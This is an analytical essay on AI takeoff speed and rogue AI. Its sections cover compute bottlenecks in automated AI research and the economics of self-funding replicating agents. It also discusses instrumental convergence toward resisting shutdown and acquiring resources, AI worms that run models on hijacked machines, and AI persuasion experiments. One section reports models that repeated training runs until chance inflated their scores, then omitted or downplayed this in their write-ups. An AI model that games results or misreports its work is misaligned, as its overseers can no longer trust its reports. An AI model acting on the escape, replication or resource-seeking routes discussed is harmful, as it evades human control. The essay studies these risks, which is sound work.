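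This disagreement is smaller than it looks. Tadepalli (1.07) and Cunningham and colleagues (1) start from almost the same returns to research. In the simple model, copies do all the work, so every gain in software becomes an equal gain in labour. The 9 per cent figure is an average over a period when people still did much of the work, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to rise.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further. Outsiders cannot check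 much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The doubling is a sign that AI R&D may have crossed the threshold beyond which it keeps accelerating on fixed compute, but it could also be a one-time gain from handing a larger share of the work to AI.

### Whether experiments hold the copies back

Copies need chips to run on, but research also needs chips for experiments. If a cluster has room for only ten large training experiments, a million researchers must share the same ten that a thousand would. This idea has a long history in economics. Aghion, Jones and Jones argued in 2017 that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

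Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, added experiments to the growth equation. They assumed an AI that fully replaces human researchers and asked how easily its labour could replace research compute. If careful thought can make up for a shortage of experiments, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If labour and experiments are complements, extra copies soon add almost nothing, and growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as research advances. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without any copies.

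In an intermediate case, λ is multiplied by the weight of labour in research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending in general. With λ at 0.5, β would then have to be below 0.35. But AI companies spend proportionally more on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model, and a weight of one third would lower the limit on β to 0.17.

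Whitfill and Wu looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to find out which case applies. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies can easily replace one with the other, they should have bought much more compute per employee, and they did. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, and any value above 1 means that compute and labour are substitutes.

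But the companies were also training much larger models, so a useful experiment also needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the newest models, instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to about zero, which means extra labour is useless without extra experiments. They had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, and the data cannot show which way of counting is right.

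The key question is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. In a summary of their paper, Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so progress in software could keep easing the compute limits on further progress. They give the same answer to the objection that training a new model takes months. Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that companies also train more ambitious models when training takes less compute. If experiments have to match the scale of the newest models, a company can run only as many as before.

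Some evidence favours the pessimists. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the initial stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Many of the improvements may therefore depend on having more compute, and copies confined to a fixed cluster could run out of improvements to find. But researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because companies were scaling up, and a million copies told to improve small models might find methods that work at small scale.

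### How much AI research AI can do now

The models above mostly concern AI that does all, or a growing share, of the research. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether current AI models can carry a research project from idea to result. It gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each, with no internet access, and asked them to invent a method for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). For comparison, Epoch used a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

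Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and at equal running time it achieved 15 per cent. Sol seems to have got that gain by copying older methods.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, did better but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper's text, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too.

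This was one task with one method for comparison, so the score is weak evidence of how models would do in other areas of research. The misleading write-ups also matter for copying. If people have to check every result, a thousand copies produce a thousand reports for the same few checkers, and the reports most likely to look good are those in which chance helped most. More labour would then speed up research only slightly until someone automated the checking reliably.

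Other tests also suggest that judgement is the weak point. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some tasks, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

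Where software can check the result automatically, AI already does a great deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out Luna's post-training from a fairly vague instruction. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company was already moving chips from other research uses to running copies of AI. For now the evidence fits Tadepalli's picture, in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks while the need for people slows the rest. It is less clear how long those remaining tasks will need people.

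### A developer's copies and rogue copies

The analysis so far applies to copies that a developer starts in its own data centres. The same equation can be used to compare this copying with rogue replication on hardware elsewhere.

If two groups have equally good software, the A terms cancel, and the ratio of their research speeds is the ratio of their compute raised to the power λ. When λ is 0.5, that means taking the square root, so a laboratory with ten times the compute works about 3.2 times as fast, and a group with 1 per cent of a laboratory's compute works a tenth as fast.

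| λ | Pace with 10 times the compute | Pace with 1% of the compute | Pace with 0.01% of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | 25% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 2.5% | 0.06% |

A low λ slows takeoff because large numbers of copies get in one another's way. For the same reason, it puts a small group at less of a disadvantage. If copies worked perfectly in parallel, the group with 1 per cent of the compute would have only 1 per cent of the pace.

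Even a tenth is hard to sustain. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, the laboratory's software doubles every year, and a rogue group starts with a stolen copy of the laboratory's best model and 1 per cent of its research labour. After three years the laboratory's software is eight times as good as it was at the start, the rogue group's is only 1.2 times as good, and the rogue group has about 0.15 per cent of the laboratory's research labour. If β is lower, so that software progress accelerates, the gap widens even faster.

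The calculation also overstates how much research the rogue group could do. Its copies have to spend part of their time earning money and keeping their machines, while the laboratory's copies can work on research full time. Training a large model also requires many chips that exchange data very quickly, as they can in a data centre but not across scattered machines. A rogue group could avoid some of the work by adopting each new open-weight model as it appears, but it would then be following public software at a delay, not making the leading models improve faster.

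A developer's own copying therefore matters far more for the speed of takeoff than rogue replication does. A developer can run more copies by assigning more chips to research, without any theft or escape. This could also be dangerous without rogue replication. If the copies that design the next model have goals their developer does not want, they already have the developer's compute, and the danger depends largely on how well people can oversee them.

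Rogue replication matters more if the leading developers slow down. If governments agreed to cut each laboratory's research compute to a tenth, the laboratories would work at 32 per cent of their former pace, with λ at 0.5. A rogue group that still had 1 per cent of one laboratory's original compute would continue at 10 per cent of that laboratory's former pace, so its speed relative to the laboratory would rise from a tenth to almost a third. If the laboratories stopped, only the rogue group would still advance, but slowly. With β also at 0.5 and no growth in its compute, it would make about as much progress in a five-year pause as the laboratory used to make in six months.

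Rogue agents could have a larger political effect on a pause in AI development than a technical one. A pause is easier to accept if everyone can verify that everyone else has stopped. Inspectors can find a company's offices, interview its staff and fine its directors, but a population of rogue agents has none of these and cannot be relied on to keep an agreement. Developers could also argue against a pause on the grounds that they need stronger models to defend against these agents.

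Governments able to enforce a pause would already be tracking large collections of chips and could use the same powers against rogue agents, which would probably keep the agents' share of compute small. The agents might still keep some, because an agreement aimed at large training runs could leave smaller machines alone, and those can still run copies of existing models. How much rogue agents would weaken a pause depends on the share of the world's compute they could gain and hold. With λ at 0.5, a group with a ten-thousandth of a laboratory's compute would need a century to match one year of the laboratory's work.

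## Getting compute outside the developer's control

An AI system will gain hardware that nobody granted it only if it tries to on its own initiative or someone directs it to. The argument that AI systems with almost any purpose would try is older than language models.

### Why a harmless goal could lead to seeking resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. His standard example is a chess-playing robot. In a 2008 conference talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that unless its designers were very careful, such a robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself and steal resources.

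Suppose a chess-playing robot always chooses the actions it expects will win the most games against good players. It can't win games while it is off, so preventing a shutdown helps it achieve its goal. More computing power would let it search more deeply for good moves, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) points out that a goal concerned only with chess gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks to get these resources.

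Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they make success more likely for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He listed survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have good reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

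Even a modest goal might not limit the demand for resources. Bostrom imagined an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

Copying strengthens the argument because it turns hardware directly into workers. Someone who acquires a thousand computers has to hire and train people before doing much with them, but an AI system could start a copy of itself on every machine that has suitable chips. Each copy would have the same skills and perhaps the same goal, and some could look for more machines. Omohundro added that copies protect a goal, since damage is usually local and a system with copies in many places loses little when one fails. In Bostrom's most extreme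 example, an agent could gradually take over much of the observable universe by building a single self-reproducing space probe.

But acquiring resources takes time and effort. Bostrom acknowledged that agents without an easy way to get resources may often find it not worth the effort, and that rival agents complicate the picture in ways nobody fully understands. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow based an objection on this point in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

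Gallow tested the idea with decision theory. He represented an agent's desires as a score for every possible state of the world, and asked what a rational agent would choose if its desires were random. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour one action and infinitely many favour the other. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve the agent's present desires and that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

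Random desires are a poor model of the systems that companies build, and Gallow assumed them only for the sake of argument. Air and colleagues note that the leading laboratories are training models to act more autonomously and to pursue long-term goals. A system with a large, open-ended task has much more use for extra hardware than one that fetches milk. But training can also instil goals that count against theft, and although copying makes each extra machine more valuable, it doesn't make the first one easier or safer to get. The argument is therefore strongest for a system that has an ambitious goal, little trained aversion to theft, and an easy, low-risk way to get hardware.

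Resource-seeking could also arise without any such reasoning. A person might instruct an agent to make as many copies of itself as possible. Selection could also favour resource-seeking. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that once agents replicate and adapt, those that earn more money or better resist interference will displace the others. This requires differences that pass from parent to copy. Selection can't act on copies with identical weights and instructions, but agents that rewrite their own instructions or train their weights further would produce some variation. It is unknown how fast selection would then change their behaviour.

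### METR's chain of conditions

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024 by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR, describes how a population of uncontrolled agents might arise. A sufficiently capable model would have to leave its developer's control through open release, theft or escape, and copies of it would have to end up running under nobody's control. The copies would then have to earn money and spend it on compute, keep running while the authorities tried to stop them, and use what they had gained to do serious harm.

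Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. They calculated that if rogue agents captured 5 per cent of the market for one common kind of online fraud, they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They thought the agents' population might reach thousands or even millions of human-equivalents, where one human-equivalent is enough AI labour to do the work of one skilled person.

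Finding no decisive barrier does not show that the outcome is likely. If each of five steps had a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, all five would happen only 17 per cent of the time. However, the first step is already complete for any open-weight model that turns out to be capable enough.

Customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 chip in mid-October, or about $24,000 for a year of continuous use, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, an income of $100 million a year would cover the rent on about 4,200 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At a tenth of that speed, each chip would contribute about 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour, to the output of a model with 49 billion active weights, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

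If an hour of human work takes 100,000 to a million tokens, as Epoch AI estimates, one chip does the work of 4 to 36 people. The 4,200 chips would do the work of 15,000 to 150,000 people, but only on tasks the model can complete. This is within METR's range, and most of the uncertainty comes from the number of tokens per task.

A workforce of that size could do a lot of damage, but it would have only a tiny share of the world's AI hardware, since $100 million is about a ten-thousandth of the roughly $1 trillion that companies now invest in AI each year. METR gave rogue replication a lower priority than this lack of barriers might suggest. The ranking makes more sense if the main concern is which AI systems will have the most compute, because a population large enough to matter can still be far too small to compete with the leading developers.

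### When a copy pays for itself

A population of agents that rents its hardware can grow only if the average copy brings in more than it costs. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for a self-funding agent as

expected revenue ≥ inference + outside tools + servers and storage + payment fees + failed attempts,

with everything measured over the same period. The last item is easy to overlook. An agent that completes one job in ten has to cover the cost of the nine failures from the pay for the tenth.

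| Hardware | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX PRO 6000 (96 GB) | about $1.40 | about $12,000 |
| One H100 (80 GB), price paid | $2.74 | $24,000 |
| One H100, median advertised price | $3.53 | $31,000 |
| Thirteen H100s, at the price paid | $36 | $312,000 |

The first price comes from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, collected on 14 November 2026. The RTX PRO 6000 is a cheaper chip with more than enough memory for the 17.5-gigabyte version of Qwen3.6-27B. A one-terabyte model needs at least thirteen H100s. Renting them would be expensive for a single copy, at about $36 an hour, but if a hundred copies shared the loaded weights, each copy's share of the rent would be 36 cents an hour.

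These sums are small beside the $50 to $100 an hour that Epoch AI used for an engineer's pay. An agent that could reliably sell an hour of engineering for close to that price would earn many times the cost of its hardware. It is much less certain that agents can do this without human help. Qu and colleagues found limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions, and no good benchmark that measures revenue and costs together. They cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent succeeded on only 2.5 per cent of complete freelance projects. That figure is probably out of date, given how quickly METR's time horizon has been doubling.

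They also mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week from online writing. Renting an H100 for a week costs $460, and renting the cheaper chip costs about $235, so the agent could not have rented either one, even with no other costs. It might have covered its costs by paying for a hosted model only when it used one, but then the provider could have cut it off.

The low cost of AI labour may also be less of an advantage than it seems. In May 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris published *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post that started a long debate. He suggested imagining a chip that costs $1 an hour and asking whether an AI system could steadily earn that much by itself. If it could, he expected the number of copies to grow roughly exponentially, at least until it reached a plateau.

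One commenter replied that companies would do this first. Any business could run the same models, reinvest the profits and rent more chips. Competition would lower the price of AI services or raise the price of chips until little profit remained for rogue agents, much as new copies push down the pay of Hanson's contract lawyers. Rogue agents would probably be worse off than companies, because they would lose money whenever a host or payment company closed an account. They would face less competition from companies in crime, but other criminals can run the same open-weight models.

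A thin profit margin matters because copies do not last forever. Qu and colleagues add a second condition, that agents must set up new copies faster than people take the old ones down. The two conditions can be combined. Let R be a copy's revenue per hour, C its costs per hour and K the cost of setting up another copy. The time a copy needs to pay for its successor is then

K ÷ (R − C).

Suppose C is $2.74 an hour and a new copy needs a week's rent in advance, so K is $460. A copy that makes $1 an hour after costs can pay for another in 460 hours, or 19 days. One that makes 10 cents an hour needs more than six months. If the average copy fails or is shut down in less time than it needs to pay for another, the population shrinks, even though every copy earns more than its rent. In a competitive market with narrow margins, defenders could therefore stop rogue copies from multiplying without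 finding them especially quickly.

The calculation assumes that each copy pays for its successor out of its own earnings. A population could still grow for a time on a large theft or on money from a human backer, and copies could pool their income so that the successful ones support the rest. But growth would not last long unless the average copy eventually made a profit.

### The 2024 debate

Segerie mainly worried that replication in the wild might be irreversible. If someone released or leaked a model that could support itself and adapt, people all over the world would have copies of the file, and any of them could restart the agents after a shutdown. He thought early versions might be easy to stop and did not expect them to kill everyone, but he expected selection to make later ones more capable and more inclined to preserve themselves. He put the chance of a gradual loss of control at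 60 per cent if agents became fully able to adapt. He said only that this might take six months or five years, and he wanted a non-proliferation treaty before it happened.

The most detailed objection was that such agents might exist but would not matter much. They would have to operate at the edges of society while people constantly tried to find them and turn them off. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories improve their own systems, with far less compute. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would attract law enforcement's attention. A superintelligent system might overcome all this, but one around human level probably would not. Meanwhile, companies would be running millions of other copies on sensitive work, including AI research, and any of those with bad goals would be much better placed to cause harm.

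The same commenter thought that people had misunderstood why researchers introduced the concept of autonomous replication. In the commenter's view, it was mainly a benchmark, chosen because it is fairly easy to test and tends to go along with more dangerous abilities. Another participant partly agreed but defended it as a useful threshold, because if a model clearly can't survive and spread without help, most of the ways it could directly cause a disaster are unlikely too. This argument does not cover the harm a model could do with the access its developer gives it.

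Several replies disputed the claim that rogue agents would fall behind. One argued that the agents could steal new models from the laboratories instead of developing their own. This would narrow the gap in model quality, but each new model would require another theft, and the agents would still have fewer chips to run it on. Another suggested that agents skilled at hacking could control more compute than the laboratories, perhaps most of the internet. But most computers on the internet don't have enough memory to run a large model, and scattered machines are badly suited to training one, so agents that controlled most of the world's devices would have a much smaller share of its AI compute.

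A third reply was that the laboratories might slow down. A critic answered that a world able to coordinate a big slowdown could probably also restrict rogue agents severely. Another participant agreed that this would reduce the risk, but guessed that a serious attempt at a slowdown might still be 20 per cent less likely to work if powerful AI agents were running outside their developers' control.

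The participants also disagreed about how society would react. Segerie's critics assumed a determined effort to hunt the agents down, but one defender of the concern was only about 60 per cent confident that humanity would respond so cautiously. They also debated how population size would affect the agents' survival. A larger population has more labour to protect itself, but it is easier to find because it buys more hardware and leaves more traces.

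By the end, the two sides were closer than they had seemed. A participant who argued that human-level rogue agents would be hard to eliminate completely said that they would probably not obtain 5 per cent of the world's AI chips, and that being able to replicate would not by itself let them take over. A critic who had said that most people could do the tasks needed to buy compute accepted that replication would probably take a decent, though not outstanding, software engineer. The two sides still disagreed about how much a small but persistent population matters. Such a population could commit crimes and complicate a pause for years while having little effect on which AI systems are the most powerful.

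### The compute leash and hijacked machines

In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI agents might turn the whole internet into a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common direction. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected reactions from security specialists, many of them sceptical. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said the internet has so many separate networks and technologies that taking over all of it would be nearly impossible, and expensive even for AI agents. Others thought the threat was serious even without a takeover of the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, said agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

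Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, objected that AI agents' need for resources is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." An ordinary botnet runs small programs on other people's devices and costs its operators little to maintain. AI agents also need a model and the compute to run it. The provider of a commercial model can monitor the agents and cut them off, while using an open-weight model means their operators have to pay for the hardware.

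The second half of this argument assumes that the agents rent their hardware. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that ran an open-weight model on the machines it hijacked in an isolated test network, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing extra. Agents that spread this way need no income for rent, because the machines' owners pay for the chips and electricity. In the formula above, C and K both fall close to zero, and the number of copies depends mainly on how fast the worm finds suitable machines and how fast people clean them.

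Hijacking doesn't entirely remove the limit Lee describes. An ordinary botnet can run on almost any connected device, but agents of this kind need at least some machines whose chips have enough memory for a capable model. Such chips are scarce and expensive, and many of them are in data centres whose owners have strong reasons to know what is running on them. Hijacked machines with less memory could run only smaller, weaker models or would have to rely on the better-equipped machines. The remaining limit is the number of vulnerable machines with enough memory, and it loosens whenever developers make smaller models more capable. Air and colleagues report that each generation of models has brought self-replication closer to cheap, widely available hardware.

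## Whether an AI needs a body to be dangerous

Many people think a rogue AI system could not be very dangerous because it would have no body, however many machines it gained. That view can rest on three different claims. Recent evidence counts strongly against the claim that real intelligence requires a body, and weakens the claim that causing great harm requires one. The third claim, that an AI system without a body could not survive without people, still holds and will do so for as long as the hardware depends on human labour.

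### Whether intelligence requires a body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people make sense of situations through their bodies, needs and practical skills. Someone who enters a kitchen sees at once that the chair is for sitting on and the hot stove is dangerous. Dreyfus thought nobody could write down all of this understanding as rules, as most AI researchers of the time were trying to do.

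The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar position through engineering. His 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation" pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that perceive and move well, then comparatively little time to produce language and reasoning. Brooks inferred that reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could cope with the physical world, so AI research should start with mobile robots. His own robots had no central plan and ran layers of simple behaviours, such as wandering and avoiding obstacles, which linked sensors almost directly to motors. Critics thought he had rejected internal models of the world altogether. He denied this, saying that a robot could have "partial models of the world", according to a historical review also titled *Intelligence without Representation*.

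Another roboticist, Hans Moravec, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec also attributed this to evolution, which had refined perception and movement for so long that people find them effortless. If reasoning is built on bodily skill, as Brooks thought, a machine that has never moved should reason badly, but Moravec's paradox allows for a machine that reasons very well even though it cannot cross a room.

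The AI models of 2026 are much closer to Moravec's machine. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days with little human help. Models without bodies also do a lot of ordinary office work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. As the agents spread, the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts.

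The same kind of model can be very bad at steering a robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected several language models to a four-legged robot and asked them to steer it once around an office using its camera. None succeeded, whatever help the researchers gave. Some missed a turn, and others wrongly inferred that they had turned. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 misjudged a small bin directly ahead as safely off to the left, and the robot caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

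Language models may well depend on human bodily experience, as defenders of embodiment can reply, because they learned from text written by people with bodies. But this doesn't imply that the finished system needs a body to use that knowledge. Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules has held up better, since language models succeeded by learning from examples instead.

Part of Brooks's view also still applies. Brooks distinguished "situated" systems, which deal continually with a changing environment, from embodied ones. An airline reservation system is situated because it responds to thousands of requests, but it has no body. A paint-spraying robot that repeats a fixed routine has a body but perceives nothing about the object in front of it. By this definition, an AI agent that runs commands and reads the results is situated but not embodied.

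Oren Etzioni had proposed studying agents of this kind in *Intelligence without Robots*, his 1993 reply to Brooks. He argued that operating systems and databases are real environments where researchers can build and test complete agents more cheaply than with robots. Some recent evidence suggests that interaction helps. On simple control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, Berman and colleagues found that newer models mostly did little better than older ones on the first attempt, but improved much more after seeing how earlier attempts had failed.

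An AI does not need a body for the abilities that matter most in the debate about rogue AI, such as programming, planning and dealing with people. Physical skills are still hard to learn from text, which greatly affects whether an AI could do without people.

### How far a software fault reaches

A program without a body can still affect equipment that computers already run. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. The computers crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. According to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), the failure grounded flights, knocked out some financial companies and news outlets, and disrupted hospitals, small businesses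 and government offices.

This was an accident, and nobody was trying to prolong it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download a fix, so technicians had to restart them one at a time and delete the faulty file. A deliberate attack could also destroy data or interfere with repairs, and the worms WannaCry and NotPetya had already done costly damage.

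However, the update reached so many computers at once because customers had given CrowdStrike privileged access. An attacker would first have to gain similar access. The outage is therefore good evidence of how much physical activity depends on a few pieces of software, but little evidence of how easily an AI system could cause such a failure. It also shows that a society can recover quickly from a severe software fault when enough people can reach the machines and know how to fix them.

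### Paying people and persuading them

Human leaders exercise power mainly by giving orders, paying wages and persuading supporters, and rarely use their own physical strength. In a 2022 post on AI systems outnumbering people, Karnofsky argued that AI systems could likewise recruit human allies and have them do physical work.

Anthropic tested a harmless version of this in Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. Anthropic wanted to see whether a model could keep a business going for days or weeks without people stepping in. Claude chose the stock and dealt with customers by text, while people handled the goods. The project shows that a model can direct physical work without a robot, but it is weak evidence about danger because everyone involved knew they were working with an AI and had no reason to refuse.

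The evidence on persuasion is much better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on a British political issue from 0 to 100, talked with a human or an AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

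The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also included professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
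| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 13.9 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it could say. Its average reply was 294 words long and began in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell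 them apart.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers with professional fundraising experience increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. These results are reassuring about lasting changes in public opinion, but less so about single actions, because someone who is convinced only briefly can still do something irreversible. The participants who donated had already given their money by the time the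 effect faded.

Copying would let an AI try to persuade more people than any human organisation could. A million copies, each holding one 14-minute conversation at a time, could complete about 100 million conversations a day. The bottleneck would be finding people willing to talk. Participants in the experiments had signed up and been paid, but most people ignore unsolicited messages, and platforms try to block automated accounts. The experiments also did not test whether an AI could persuade someone to break the law or betray an employer, which would help a rogue system more than slightly shifting many people's political views.

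The claim that an AI needs a body to cause serious harm looks weak. The best counterargument is that human help is also a weakness, because each accomplice can refuse, make mistakes or go to the police, and a plan that needs many of them is hard to keep secret. But criminal organisations and hostile governments have the same problem, and some still do enormous damage. Ordinary workers may also help without knowing what their work is for. Whether a program could cause a permanent catastrophe through networks and human help alone remains unsettled, because the evidence from outages, shops and donation experiments involves much smaller harms.

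### What hardware needs from people

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, described to ABC News a scenario in which an AI system moves to rented or hacked hardware that its developer does not control. "They can't unplug you," Aguirre said of the developer. The hardware's owner could still unplug the AI, and even if the owner never noticed it, the AI would need people to keep its machines running.

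Hardware breaks often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and the company traced most of them to hardware. Many faults need only a restart or a way around the faulty machine, but others need a person to replace a part. The parts come from long supply chains, and the most advanced chips come from a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, whose lithography machines are made by a single Dutch company, ASML.

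If an AI system suddenly lost all human labour, electricity would become a problem much sooner than broken chips. If 5 per cent of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would take more than 13 years to lose half. But power stations need fuel, inspection and repair, and a data centre's backup generators typically carry enough fuel for a day or two. Solar panels and batteries could keep a small cluster going longer, but storms, failed cooling pumps and worn-out batteries would eventually shut it down too.

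An AI system that disabled society today would therefore soon disable itself. This is a strong objection to stories in which software wipes out humanity overnight and then keeps running alone. But it applies only to a system that aims to keep running and foresees the consequences of its actions. An agent following a destructive person's instructions, or one whose task ends within a week, might not have that aim, and a badly designed agent might cause a collapse by mistake.

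A system that did plan ahead would have good reason to keep the economy running, because it would need people to make chips and repair power stations. It could seek influence over companies and governments while people kept doing that work. Depending on people would make a sudden collapse less attractive to such a system, but it would not prevent people from gradually losing control. The dependence could also end if robots learned to do the work.

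### What robots can do so far

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that existing robots can perform about three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work are among the jobs most open to automation. An AI system without human help would also need a lot of repair work, but general repair is among the jobs least open to automation because robots can do little of it even in highly controlled settings.

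Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks, and if past price trends continue, that share would take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. Welding shows why robots often cost more. A robot with a camera can make the weld, but automating the rest of the job too, including moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as a human worker, according to the Korean news report *Robots can do 74% of physical tasks* (Choi, 2026).

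The price of robots is a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt them. It matters less to an AI system trying to survive without people, because that system would have no cheaper workers to hire. Such a system would depend mainly on whether robots can do the work at all. Anthropic finds that each year robots become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously could not. At that rate, they would still be unable to do about a fifth of physical tasks in ten years.

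Language models might speed this up by making robots easier to program and control. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) divided eight employees with little robotics experience into two teams and asked each to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed. Its biggest advantage was connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors, which the other team managed only after a hint from the organisers. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously. Claude Opus 4.1, the model the Claude team used, could not do the tasks alone.

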